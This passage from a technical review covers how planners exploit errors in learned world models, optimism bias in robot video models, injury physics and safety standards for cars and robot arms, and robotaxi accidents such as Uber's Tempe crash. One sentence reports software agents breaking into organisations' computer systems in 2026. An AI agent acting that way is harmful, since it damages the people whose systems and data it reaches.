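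Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. These percentages probably overstate the damage a little, because a planner with 30 tries will sometimes find a working plan by luck and then lose it. But luck would not explain why the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one in all 61 cases on Wall where they could compare the two.

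The bad plans were hard to spot from the model's output. The predicted cost was about as low for failed plans as for successful ones, and the predicted final scene usually looked like a real one. Tian and colleagues tried several scores meant to detect unfamiliar predictions, but none reliably separated failed plans from successful ones. Limiting every action to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It didn't change the share on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the individual actions in those plans were already ordinary and only their sequence was unusual.

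A model can be useful for choosing among ordinary actions but still mislead a long search. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions to lower the predicted cost. In a simulated maze, the first 10 adjustments reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0 in the model's own units. After 90 adjustments, the real error was 23.4, but the gap between real and predicted error had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

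Liu and colleagues then tested how well the same model could pick the best of eight candidates. It was right 27% of the time with recorded movements and 12% with the results of the long search, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The difference may be partly because search results resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. In the simplest alternative to the search, a separate network proposed 100 movements aimed at the goal and the world model picked one. The real error was 20.2, lower than the search achieved at any length they tested.

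### How often the model is to blame

Jia and colleagues warn that a failed plan is not always the model's fault. They took problems with a known solution and compared the model's score for that solution with its scores for the actions the planner had tried. If the known solution scores best, the model ranked it correctly and the search failed to find it. If one of the tried actions scores at least as well, the model's scoring is at fault.

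On PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, the known solution scored best in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with a second model, so the planner needed to search more in those cases. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's own candidates. The scoring rule itself was sound there, because it separated successes from failures well on images of what really happened, but it did little better than guessing on the model's predictions.

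On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues retrieved similar movements from recorded demonstrations and had the robot perform their average, without using the world model. The robot solved 127 of 168 new tasks this way. When the world model chose among the retrieved movements, the robot solved at most 87.

When the team doubled the distance to the goal on PushT, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures. This fits the bound above, because errors can grow more over a longer rollout and the planner has more of them to select from.

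Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures on Wall to insufficient search, while Tian and colleagues found that more search made results there worse. Both findings can be right. Jia and colleagues' label means that the model would have scored a known solution higher than the plan the search produced, but the model may still have scored that plan too highly. The same search can therefore miss the best plan and move towards one that the model overrates.

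A more powerful search does not always exploit the model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners, some that follow the model's gradients and some that draw random samples. When planning ten steps ahead, all of them overestimated the expected reward by nearly the same amount, about 2.05 to 2.19 points. The researchers had expected some optimism because of how they trained the estimate of later rewards. In that system, most of the excess seems to come from the training and little from the choice of search method.

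### Making the planner wary of what the model doesn't know

Researchers have worked on planner exploitation for years, mostly with simpler models than today's. PETS, from 2018, trains several neural networks on the same data and evaluates each candidate plan with all of them. If only one network is wrong about an action, the others dilute its mistake. MBPO, from 2019, trains a policy on imagined experience but keeps the rollouts short and starts them from real recorded states, which limits compounding. MOPO, from 2020, deals with a harder case, in which the system has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out to correct its mistakes. Its remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

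$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward the model predicts for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that uncertainty gets. In MOPO, several networks each predict a spread for the next state, and the largest spread is used as $u$. A planner that minimises cost can add $\lambda u$ to the cost instead.

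In the example with 800 actions, suppose $u$ equals the true scoring error and $\lambda$ is 2. The best familiar action then has a penalised cost of about 8.5 + 2 = 10.5, and the best unfamiliar one about 5.5 + 6 = 11.5, so the planner now picks the familiar action. With $\lambda$ at 1, it would still have wrongly picked the unfamiliar one. A very large $\lambda$ would make it reject every unfamiliar action, including an emergency manoeuvre that nobody had recorded.

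The penalty works only if $u$ is high where the model is wrong. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake with high confidence. On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the bad plans to position labels in the released training data that disagreed with the camera frames. Several networks trained on those labels would probably learn the same error, and their agreement would make the plan look safe.

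Tian and colleagues tested a different repair. A small extra network infers the movement between consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalizes the plan if this doesn't match the planned movement. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% that the team reached by correcting the labels and training the model further. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. When the robot replanned as it went, the check raised success with the cube from 70% to 81%. All of these tests ran in simulation. The check cannot catch a prediction that is wrong but consistent with the planned movement, such as one that leaves out a person.

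### Optimism bias

A model can be wrongly optimistic about a single action, without any search. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, define optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which the model predicts success:

$$\mathrm{OB}(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat v^{-}, g) \;\middle|\; Y(v^{*-}, g) = 0\,\right]$$

$W$ is the world model and $g$ the task. $\hat v^{-}$ is the video the model predicts for a failing action, and $v^{*-}$ is what would really happen. $Y$ is 1 if the video shows the task completed and 0 otherwise. The bias is 0 if the model predicts failure for every failing action and 1 if it predicts success for all of them.

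To create failing actions, Yang and colleagues took successful recordings and spoiled the movement without changing the starting picture. They used six alterations:

- *Weak grip:* the hand's closing command drops by half from 40% of the way through the movement.
- *Early release:* the hand's commands drop to 2% of their value while the arm is still carrying the object.
- *Slip while carrying:* the hand's movements happen too early, so it opens before the arm arrives.
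- *Unsteady contact:* both arms shake during the grasp.
- *Tilted wrist:* both wrists turn by an extra 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees.
- *Overshoot:* the arm's approach movement is 30% too large.

Each task used three of these. Models that take motor commands as input received the altered numbers. For models that take text, the team described the failure in words, for example that the robot lets go too early. The table gives the main results. Optimism bias is 100 minus the published score for preserving failures.

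| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed (%) | Optimism bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 14 | 51.3 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 92 | 76.9 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 18 | 87.2 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 92 | 87.2 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 68 | 82.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 54 | 84.6 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76 | 69.2 |
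| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92 | 43.6 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96 | 43.6 |
| WanX | Text | 70 | 53.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 64.1 |

Nine of the 12 configurations have a bias above 50%. Skill at normal tasks does not prevent this bias, since Kling completed every normal task but missed nearly two thirds of the failures. Size does not seem to help either, as the larger DreamDojo models did no better than the smaller ones. Small differences in the table mean little, because the percentages are consistent with only about 39 test cases per model.

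The scores can also count faults other than false success, because an automated judge compares late frames of the normal and altered videos and marks the model as biased if the object is in roughly the same place in both. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of normal tasks, so it can hardly have been predicting success 87% of the time. More likely, it ignored the altered commands and produced much the same unsuccessful video twice. False success is the natural explanation for DreamDojo-GR1 14B, which completed 92% of normal tasks, though both faults are bad for a planner.

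The two input types are also hard to compare. A text model only has to depict a failure that the sentence already describes, while a model that takes motor commands has to predict from the numbers that the apple will fall. The results with motor commands are more relevant to controlling a robot, and they are worse on the whole. The judge also missed two thirds of the Happy Horse videos that people had marked as biased, so that model's real rate is probably higher than the one in the table. The benchmark treats every altered movement as one that would fail, though half the normal grip might still hold a light object. WorldOracle, another benchmark, avoids that assumption by comparing predictions with real executions.

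### Training on failures

Yang and colleagues think the bias comes from the training data. People who collect robot demonstrations usually keep the successful ones and discard the rest, so a model trains on thousands of examples of hands reaching for apples, and in almost all of them the apple is lifted. They describe the model's prediction as combining what usually happens in such a scene with what the action implies. Suppose the scene alone gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of success, and the loose grip shifts the odds towards failure by a factor of 10. The combined odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of success.

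Their own results fit this explanation. The "GR1" models in the table were trained further on demonstrations by a humanoid robot. This training raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but its bias also rose, from 51.3% to 76.9%. The larger model's bias stayed at 87.2%.

*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious remedy of training the model on failures. The team produced the failures in a simulator by taking successful grasps and shifting the gripper, rotating it or closing it at the wrong moment. They then recorded how the object slid, tipped or slipped. The simulated part of the dataset has 62,125 recordings of 96 objects. About half of the segments used for training came from failed attempts.

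Before this training, the models were poor at predicting where objects would go. Zhao and colleagues compared five of them with a baseline that repeats the first frame, so that nothing ever moves. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

The extra training reduced Nvidia's Cosmos3 Nano's average error in object position by 28.2%, from 9.07 to 6.51 pixels. For objects that were not in the extra training data, the error fell by 35.0%. Most of the improvement came from the recordings, which alone reduced the error to 6.81 pixels. The rest came from two additions to the training objective, one that gives more weight to the area around the contact and one that teaches the model to follow points on an object's surface.

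The most important test for planning used 100 pairs of recordings, each with the same starting picture but different actions. The original Cosmos3 Nano was worse at predicting how the two outcomes would differ than a baseline in which the picture never changes. The extra training reduced the model's error by 43.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing half of the successful recordings with failed grasps in which the gripper had closed. The error on such grasps fell by 18.0%, from 12.78 to 10.48 pixels, while the error for securely held objects rose slightly, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels. A model apparently needs successful grasps to learn that a firmly held object stays in the hand, and failed ones to learn what happens when the grip isn't firm.

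The remedy helped LingBot-VA about as much as Cosmos3 Nano, but it raised DreamDojo's object error from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, which is worse than repeating the first frame. DreamDojo did get better at predicting the gripper. The experiment measured the accuracy of predicted videos, not how often a model predicts success for a failing action, so we don't yet know how far the remedy would lower the rates in the table above. On real recordings of failures, the team measured an improvement in picture quality but not in object motion. Zhao and colleagues leave using these predictions to control a robot for future work.

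## What makes a physical error severe, and how it compares with an error in text

A robot that misjudges its gripper's path by three centimetres may knock over a cup or trap someone's finger. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is to occur. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) describe a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, which results in 100 mistakes a day. They write that this could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital, although the probability of a mistake is 1% per movement in both places.

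Engineers reduce the severity and the probability of a physical error by different means. A better forecast makes a robot arm hit people less often, while a lighter or slower arm makes each hit less harmful. The two are not fully independent, though, because a forecast that is corrected too late can turn a near miss into a collision, or a slow collision into a fast one.

### How one second of delay becomes an injury

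A moving machine of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has a kinetic energy of

$$K = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

For a car of 1,500 kilograms, that is about 52 kilojoules at 30 km/h and 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h. The speed rises by two thirds, but the energy rises by a factor of almost 2.8. The brakes have to remove all of it, so the braking distance grows by the same factor. The car also covers some distance before the brakes act, which gives a total stopping distance of

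$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t$ is the delay before braking and $a$ is the deceleration.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the road 25 metres ahead of a driverless car. The car normally takes 0.3 seconds to detect a hazard and apply the brakes, and it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. This time its model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will wait at the kerb, so the car keeps its speed for another 1.0 second, until new camera frames show that the prediction was wrong. By then the pedestrian is standing in the car's path.

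At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the car covers 10.8 metres during the 1.3 seconds of delay and 5.0 metres while braking. It stops with more than nine metres to spare. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it covers 18.1 metres before it begins to brake. It then needs 13.8 metres to stop and has only 6.9, so it hits the pedestrian at

$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(25 - v\,t)} = \sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 6.9} \approx 9.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

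or about 35 km/h. With a correct forecast it would have stopped after 17.9 metres.

The lower speed makes a crash less severe and also lets the car tolerate a larger forecast error. At 30 km/h, the forecast could be off by about 2.1 seconds without the car touching the pedestrian, compared with only about half a second at 50 km/h. A driverless car that slows down near people therefore depends less on accurate predictions.

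A total delay of 1.3 seconds is close to the time an attentive human driver needs to react to something unexpected. The wrong forecast in this example therefore removes the faster reaction that justified automatic braking.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated how injury risk varies with impact speed, using 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Databases like the ones they used contain too many severe crashes, so they weighted the cases to match national figures. The risk of at least a moderate injury reached 50% at 35 km/h, the risk of at least a serious injury at 49 km/h and the risk of death at 68 km/h. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which funded the work, classes a broken bone or concussion, for example, as moderate and a bone that protrudes from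 the skin as serious (*Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, 2024).

Monfort and Mueller publish a formula for each curve. With the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front end at their averages, the risk of a serious or worse injury at $v$ km/h is

$$P(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.460 - 0.091\,(v - 42.8)}}$$

At 35 km/h, this formula gives about 24%. The matching formulas give about 51% for at least a moderate injury and 1.4% for death. The published coefficients are rounded, so each figure could be off by a few percentage points.

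The next table repeats the calculation for other forecast errors, with everything else unchanged.

| Delay added by the wrong forecast | Impact speed, starting at 30 km/h | Impact speed, starting at 50 km/h | Risk of serious injury or death, starting at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops in time | Stops 10 cm short | None |
| 0.75 s | Stops in time | 25 km/h | 11% |
| 1.0 s | Stops in time | 35 km/h | 24% |
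| 1.5 s | Stops in time | 50 km/h (no braking) | 55% |

Average error is a poor measure of severity here too. A model that is always 0.3 seconds late never causes this collision. A model that is on time in four cases out of five and 1.5 seconds late in the fifth has the same average error, but in the fifth case the car hits the pedestrian at full speed.

The risk of serious injury depends on the person's age and the height of the vehicle's front as well as on speed. By the same formula, the risk at 35 km/h is roughly 16% for a 25-year-old and 45% for a 75-year-old. It is roughly 20% if the vehicle's front is as tall as that of the median car in the sample and 36% if it is as tall as that of the median pickup, because a tall front hits the torso instead of the legs. These differences are uncertain because the sample is small. The sample also contains no children, and even an ordinary car may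 hit a child higher on the body because children are shorter.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers grade each hazardous event on three scales. A hazardous event is a fault combined with a situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that fail on a dark, winding country road. The same failure in a lit car park would be a different event with different grades.

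- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- *Exposure* runs from E0, for situations so rare as to be incredible, to E4, for situations with a high probability. City traffic is E4 for a city taxi.
- *Controllability* runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable. As Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains, this means control by the driver and not by the vehicle's own electronics.

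The grades combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. If any grade is 0, no ASIL applies. Otherwise, adding the three grades gives the same result as the standard's table: a sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. With a lower sum, ordinary quality management is enough.

For the car that brakes one second late, exposure is E4, and controllability is C3 because nobody is at the wheel. Under the standard's guidance, severity is S2 if the event carries more than a 10% chance of an injury rated 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury rated 5 or 6. Monfort and Mueller's "serious" category starts at 3, so their 24% makes this crash at least S2. With S2, the three ratings add up to 9, which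 gives ASIL C.

But engineers grade the hazard as a whole rather than a single instance of it. If the pedestrian had been 18 metres away instead of 25, the car would have hit them at 50 km/h without braking. The risk of death at that speed is close to 10%, and critical injuries that people survive also count towards S3. S3 and ASIL D therefore seem the better classification. If an attentive driver could brake in time, the controllability rating might fall to C2, and the ASIL from D to C.

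These grades describe the hazard well, but ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. A model that works as its developers intended but still predicts the wrong thing is not malfunctioning in that sense. The later section on evidence before release discusses the other standards that cover that case.

### When a robot arm touches someone

A car's weight makes little difference to how badly it injures a pedestrian because, as IIHS points out, even a small car vastly outweighs a person. A robot arm's weight matters a good deal when the arm is lighter than the person it hits, as it can be. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) start from the rules for robots that share a workspace with people and derive, step by step, a simple model that explains both cases.

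They treat the arm and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them to represent skin and flesh. These are effective masses, meaning the amount of arm or body that takes part in the collision. The arm arrives at speed $v$ and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force is greatest. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed. The kinetic energy missing at that moment is in the spring:

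$$\Delta K = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\,v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram person, $\mu$ is 71 kilograms, and doubling the car's mass raises it only to 73. When a robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms hits someone's back, which has an effective mass of 40, $\mu$ is 4.4 kilograms, and doubling the arm's effective mass raises it to 8.

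A spring under a force $F$ stores an energy of $F^2/2k$. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest force we are willing to allow, setting the two energies equal gives the highest acceptable speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

The values of $F_{\max}$ come from ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that work close to people, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The standard now lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It separates transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps it. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* cites limits of 280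 newtons in the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

 The figures in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) are for the non-dominant hand.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms reaches for a box at 1 metre per second. Its world model predicts that a worker's hand will be gone by the time the gripper arrives, but the hand is still there. The paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), named after the specification, gives the hand's effective mass as 0.6 kilograms and its stiffness as 75 newtons per millimetre. If the hand is in free air, the peak force is about 206 newtons. This is below the limit of 280 newtons, so the transient contact is acceptable and may hurt but is unlikely to injure.

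If the hand is resting against the box, it cannot recoil. Treating it as immovable gives a peak force of about 866 newtons, three times the early limit and six times the later one. Flesh does not behave like a simple spring under that much compression, so the exact number is unreliable, but the contact is clearly quasi-static and far above the limit. The model's mistake and the speed were the same in both cases, and only the hand's position differed. A model that no longer tracks the hand cannot provide that position. According to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots.

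To be sure of staying within the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand, this arm would have to move no faster than 0.16 metres per second, compared with almost 1.4 for a free hand, where the limit is 280 newtons. The lower speed assumes that the trapped hand is immovable. Zanella and colleagues argue for this assumption, and it seems physically correct. They note that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for a trapped hand but keeps the hand's ordinary mass in the formula, which would allow 0.68 metres per second. Even 0.16 may be too fast. When *ISO/TS 15066* compared calculated forces with measured ones, a calculation with an immovable body part came out more than 100 newtons too low for two robots in one position.

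Part of the difficulty is that the arm's effective mass changes with its posture. The specification allows an estimate of the load plus half the moving mass. Zanella and colleagues say this estimate is too cautious in many postures and not cautious enough in others. For similar reasons, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) argues that the simple method gives no formal guarantee for all collaborative robots.

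The limits mark the onset of pain, not injury, so they are much stricter than any that apply to cars. Researchers at the University of Mainz derived many of them from slow pressure tests on 100 healthy adults. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* found that its subjects began to feel pain below the limits but could bear forces above them, and very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. An arm that slightly exceeds a limit will therefore usually hurt someone without injuring them. The same can't be assumed for children or frail patients, because the Mainz tests didn't include them.

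For a given force, the contact area determines the pressure. If pressure limits the arm's speed, spreading the contact over two square centimetres instead of one doubles the permitted speed, and a screwdriver in the gripper reduces it sharply. This is one reason the 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that collaboration is now a property of the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task. An arm that is harmless with a sponge therefore needs a new assessment when it picks up a knife.

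Two of the ways engineers protect people around a robot arm differ in how much they depend on prediction. With power and force limiting, the robot moves slowly enough that a collision stays within those limits. This works even if every forecast is wrong, but the robot is slow even when nobody is near. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot moves fast and slows or stops when someone approaches. It gets more work done, but if it fails to detect someone, the arm could hit them while moving fast. If a developer relies on a world model to predict how close people will come, a prediction error can remove the protection when someone needs it, a risk that a separate safety-rated sensor would avoid.

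According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218 excludes medical robots, consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public. The limits also don't cover a robot that spills hot coffee on someone without touching them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. They argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm from impact, and that a rule based on avoiding collisions suits cars better than robots, because most useful robot tasks require contact.

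### Differences from text that hold for every moving machine

The time available to prevent a physical error depends on speed and distance, not on how long a person needs to review a decision. In the braking example, the car was travelling at 50 km/h and had to start braking within about 0.8 seconds to avoid the pedestrian. An engineer can make a payment wait an hour for approval or hold an email in a queue, but a car at that speed covers another 13.9 metres every second while someone considers the forecast. The only way to gain time is to slow down beforehand. The time available ranges from a fraction of a second on a road to many seconds for a slow arm in an empty laboratory.

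Some physical errors also cannot be undone. Alt and colleagues consider this irreversibility the most dangerous property of such systems, which is fair for injuries but too broad as a general claim. A robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can move it back, and many digital errors, such as leaking a medical record, are permanent. But software developers can often save a copy of a system before a risky step and restore it afterwards, or try the step on an exact copy first. Nobody can do either with a street or a human hand, and a world model is only an approximate substitute for an exact copy.

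The remaining general difference favours the machine, because engineers can limit the severity of many physical errors without improving the model. A torque limit on a motor, a low top speed or a padded gripper works the same way whatever the model predicts. An arm held to 0.16 metres per second by an independent controller will not crush a hand by striking it, whatever its planner outputs. A chatbot has no comparable setting, because the harm a sentence can do does not depend on a physical quantity that engineers could cap. These limits do not prevent every severe error, as the examples of the knife and the toddler show, and those that reduce speed can make a machine less useful. A car limited to 15 km/h would rarely kill anyone, but few people would use it because it would be so slow.

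### Differences that depend on deployment

The most familiar contrast is that someone reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens. ISO 26262 was not written for chatbots, but its concept of controllability, meaning whether a person can still prevent the harm, is useful here. A reader is a safeguard only if they can recognise the error. A pharmacist will probably notice a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer, but a parent who asks because she doesn't know the right dose probably won't.

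Many language models now power software agents that run commands, change files and send messages without showing each step to a person. Some robots, by contrast, wait for approval, and V-JEPA 2-AC planned slowly enough for someone to step in between movements. An agent with access to a bank account may give people less chance to intervene than either.

A chatbot can usually refuse a request safely, though not when someone needs first-aid instructions immediately. Whether a machine can safely stop depends on what it is doing. A robot arm that has not started to move can safely stay where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a robot that freezes while supporting a patient may drop or trap them. Even an arm that stops on contact can keep doing harm. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that in a pinching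 contact the force stays constant once the robot has stopped. The arm has to back away, or let someone push it away, to release the trapped hand. Designers of physical systems therefore have to work out a safe stopping behaviour for each situation.

A single flaw can also repeat across every machine that runs the same model. Suppose 2,000 taxis each drive 200 kilometres a day, and a certain forecast error causes a collision once per million kilometres. The fleet would have one such collision every two and a half days, while a private driver with the same weakness might never have one in a lifetime. Language models have the same problem, since millions of people may ask one model similar questions and get the same wrong answer. A single correction also reaches every copy, provided the developer can deliver it.

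Changing or shutting down a deployed system is often harder with robots. Alt and colleagues point out that doing this for a fleet may require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes, and that a permanent network connection for remote control creates its own security and privacy risks. A company can replace a chatbot on its own servers within hours. But a language model that anyone can download is just as hard to recall as a robot fleet, and a connected taxi fleet can be quite easy to update, so this difference also comes from how a system is deployed, not from whether it is physical.

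A flaw in a world model can affect more than a single fleet. In the Stanford policy brief, Zhang and colleagues warn that every system trained in a faulty learned environment, and every certification that relies on it, inherits the fault "silently, at scale". If two competing robot makers train and test in the same simulator, and it gives wet floors too much grip, both makers' robots may slip on real ones. A hospital that buys from both would then have much less protection than it expects.

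AI systems without bodies can also do grave harm. People have linked several deaths to conversations with chatbots, although it is hard to establish how far a chatbot caused any one of them. In 2026, software agents broke into real organisations' computer systems. Such a breach can affect thousands of people at once, while a single robot or car can usually reach only those nearby.

The claim holds up better when limited to fast or powerful machines close to people. If such a machine acts on a wrong prediction, it can cause a serious injury within a second or two, with no further decision by anyone. A wrong sentence usually causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, which gives that person, or somebody around them, a chance to stop. That chance disappears when a language model controls equipment directly, as in the earlier example of the shut-off valve. Most errors by a light,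 slow robot kept away from people will do no more than break a cup or waste a few minutes' work.

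## Accidents in which a wrong prediction moved a vehicle or robot

Several companies that test or run driverless cars have told US regulators that one of their vehicles hit something because its software mispredicted a movement. Most of these accounts are recall reports, short documents in which a company describes a defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The companies usually don't publish the data behind them. The oldest case is much better documented because an independent federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigated it.

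Many robotaxi recalls concern faults other than wrong predictions. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A car can do that without mispredicting anyone's movement, so the cases below include only accidents for which somebody has explained what the software got wrong, plus one collision for comparison.

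### Uber in Tempe: losing a pedestrian's past movements

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself and had approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Its sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her from then on.

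Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). For instance, it generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the "other" class, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software dropped the tracking history and started again from a single position.

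| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
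| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Two of the woman's positions, half a second apart, would have been enough to show that she was walking across the road. After most changes in how it classified her, the software had only one position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same class long enough to record more positions, the prediction was hardly better, because the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Keeping her earlier positions when the class changed would probably not have been enough unless the software also allowed for the possibility that she was crossing. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian,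 and it never classified her as one.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast placed her outside the car's path, so the planner did not slow the car for her. The small drop in speed was for a right turn further on. The planner then set a path around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no room to steer past, and the software detected an emergency.

At that point the software held back the brakes for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her during that second. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce a collision's severity. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.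 The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). By the injury curve in the previous section, an impact at that speed carries roughly an 80% risk of serious injury or death.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked immediately at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 17 mph. But a second limit let the deceleration rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. More braking time was lost in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the software was tracking the woman but predicted no conflict.

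Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo has an interest in the result, but the difference from the actual crash is large.

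The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor supervision of operators. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

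After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The company's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times before the crash without this leading Uber to fix the flaw.

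### A bending bus and a backwards pickup

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into a city bus in San Francisco. The bus, which had a flexible joint in the middle, had pulled out of a stop in front of the car. The car's software detected both halves of the bus at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear half blocked the view of its front half. The bus then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on April 3, the software treated the hidden front half as still moving forward and predicted that the rear half would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, a figure The Robot Report attributes to Cruise. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

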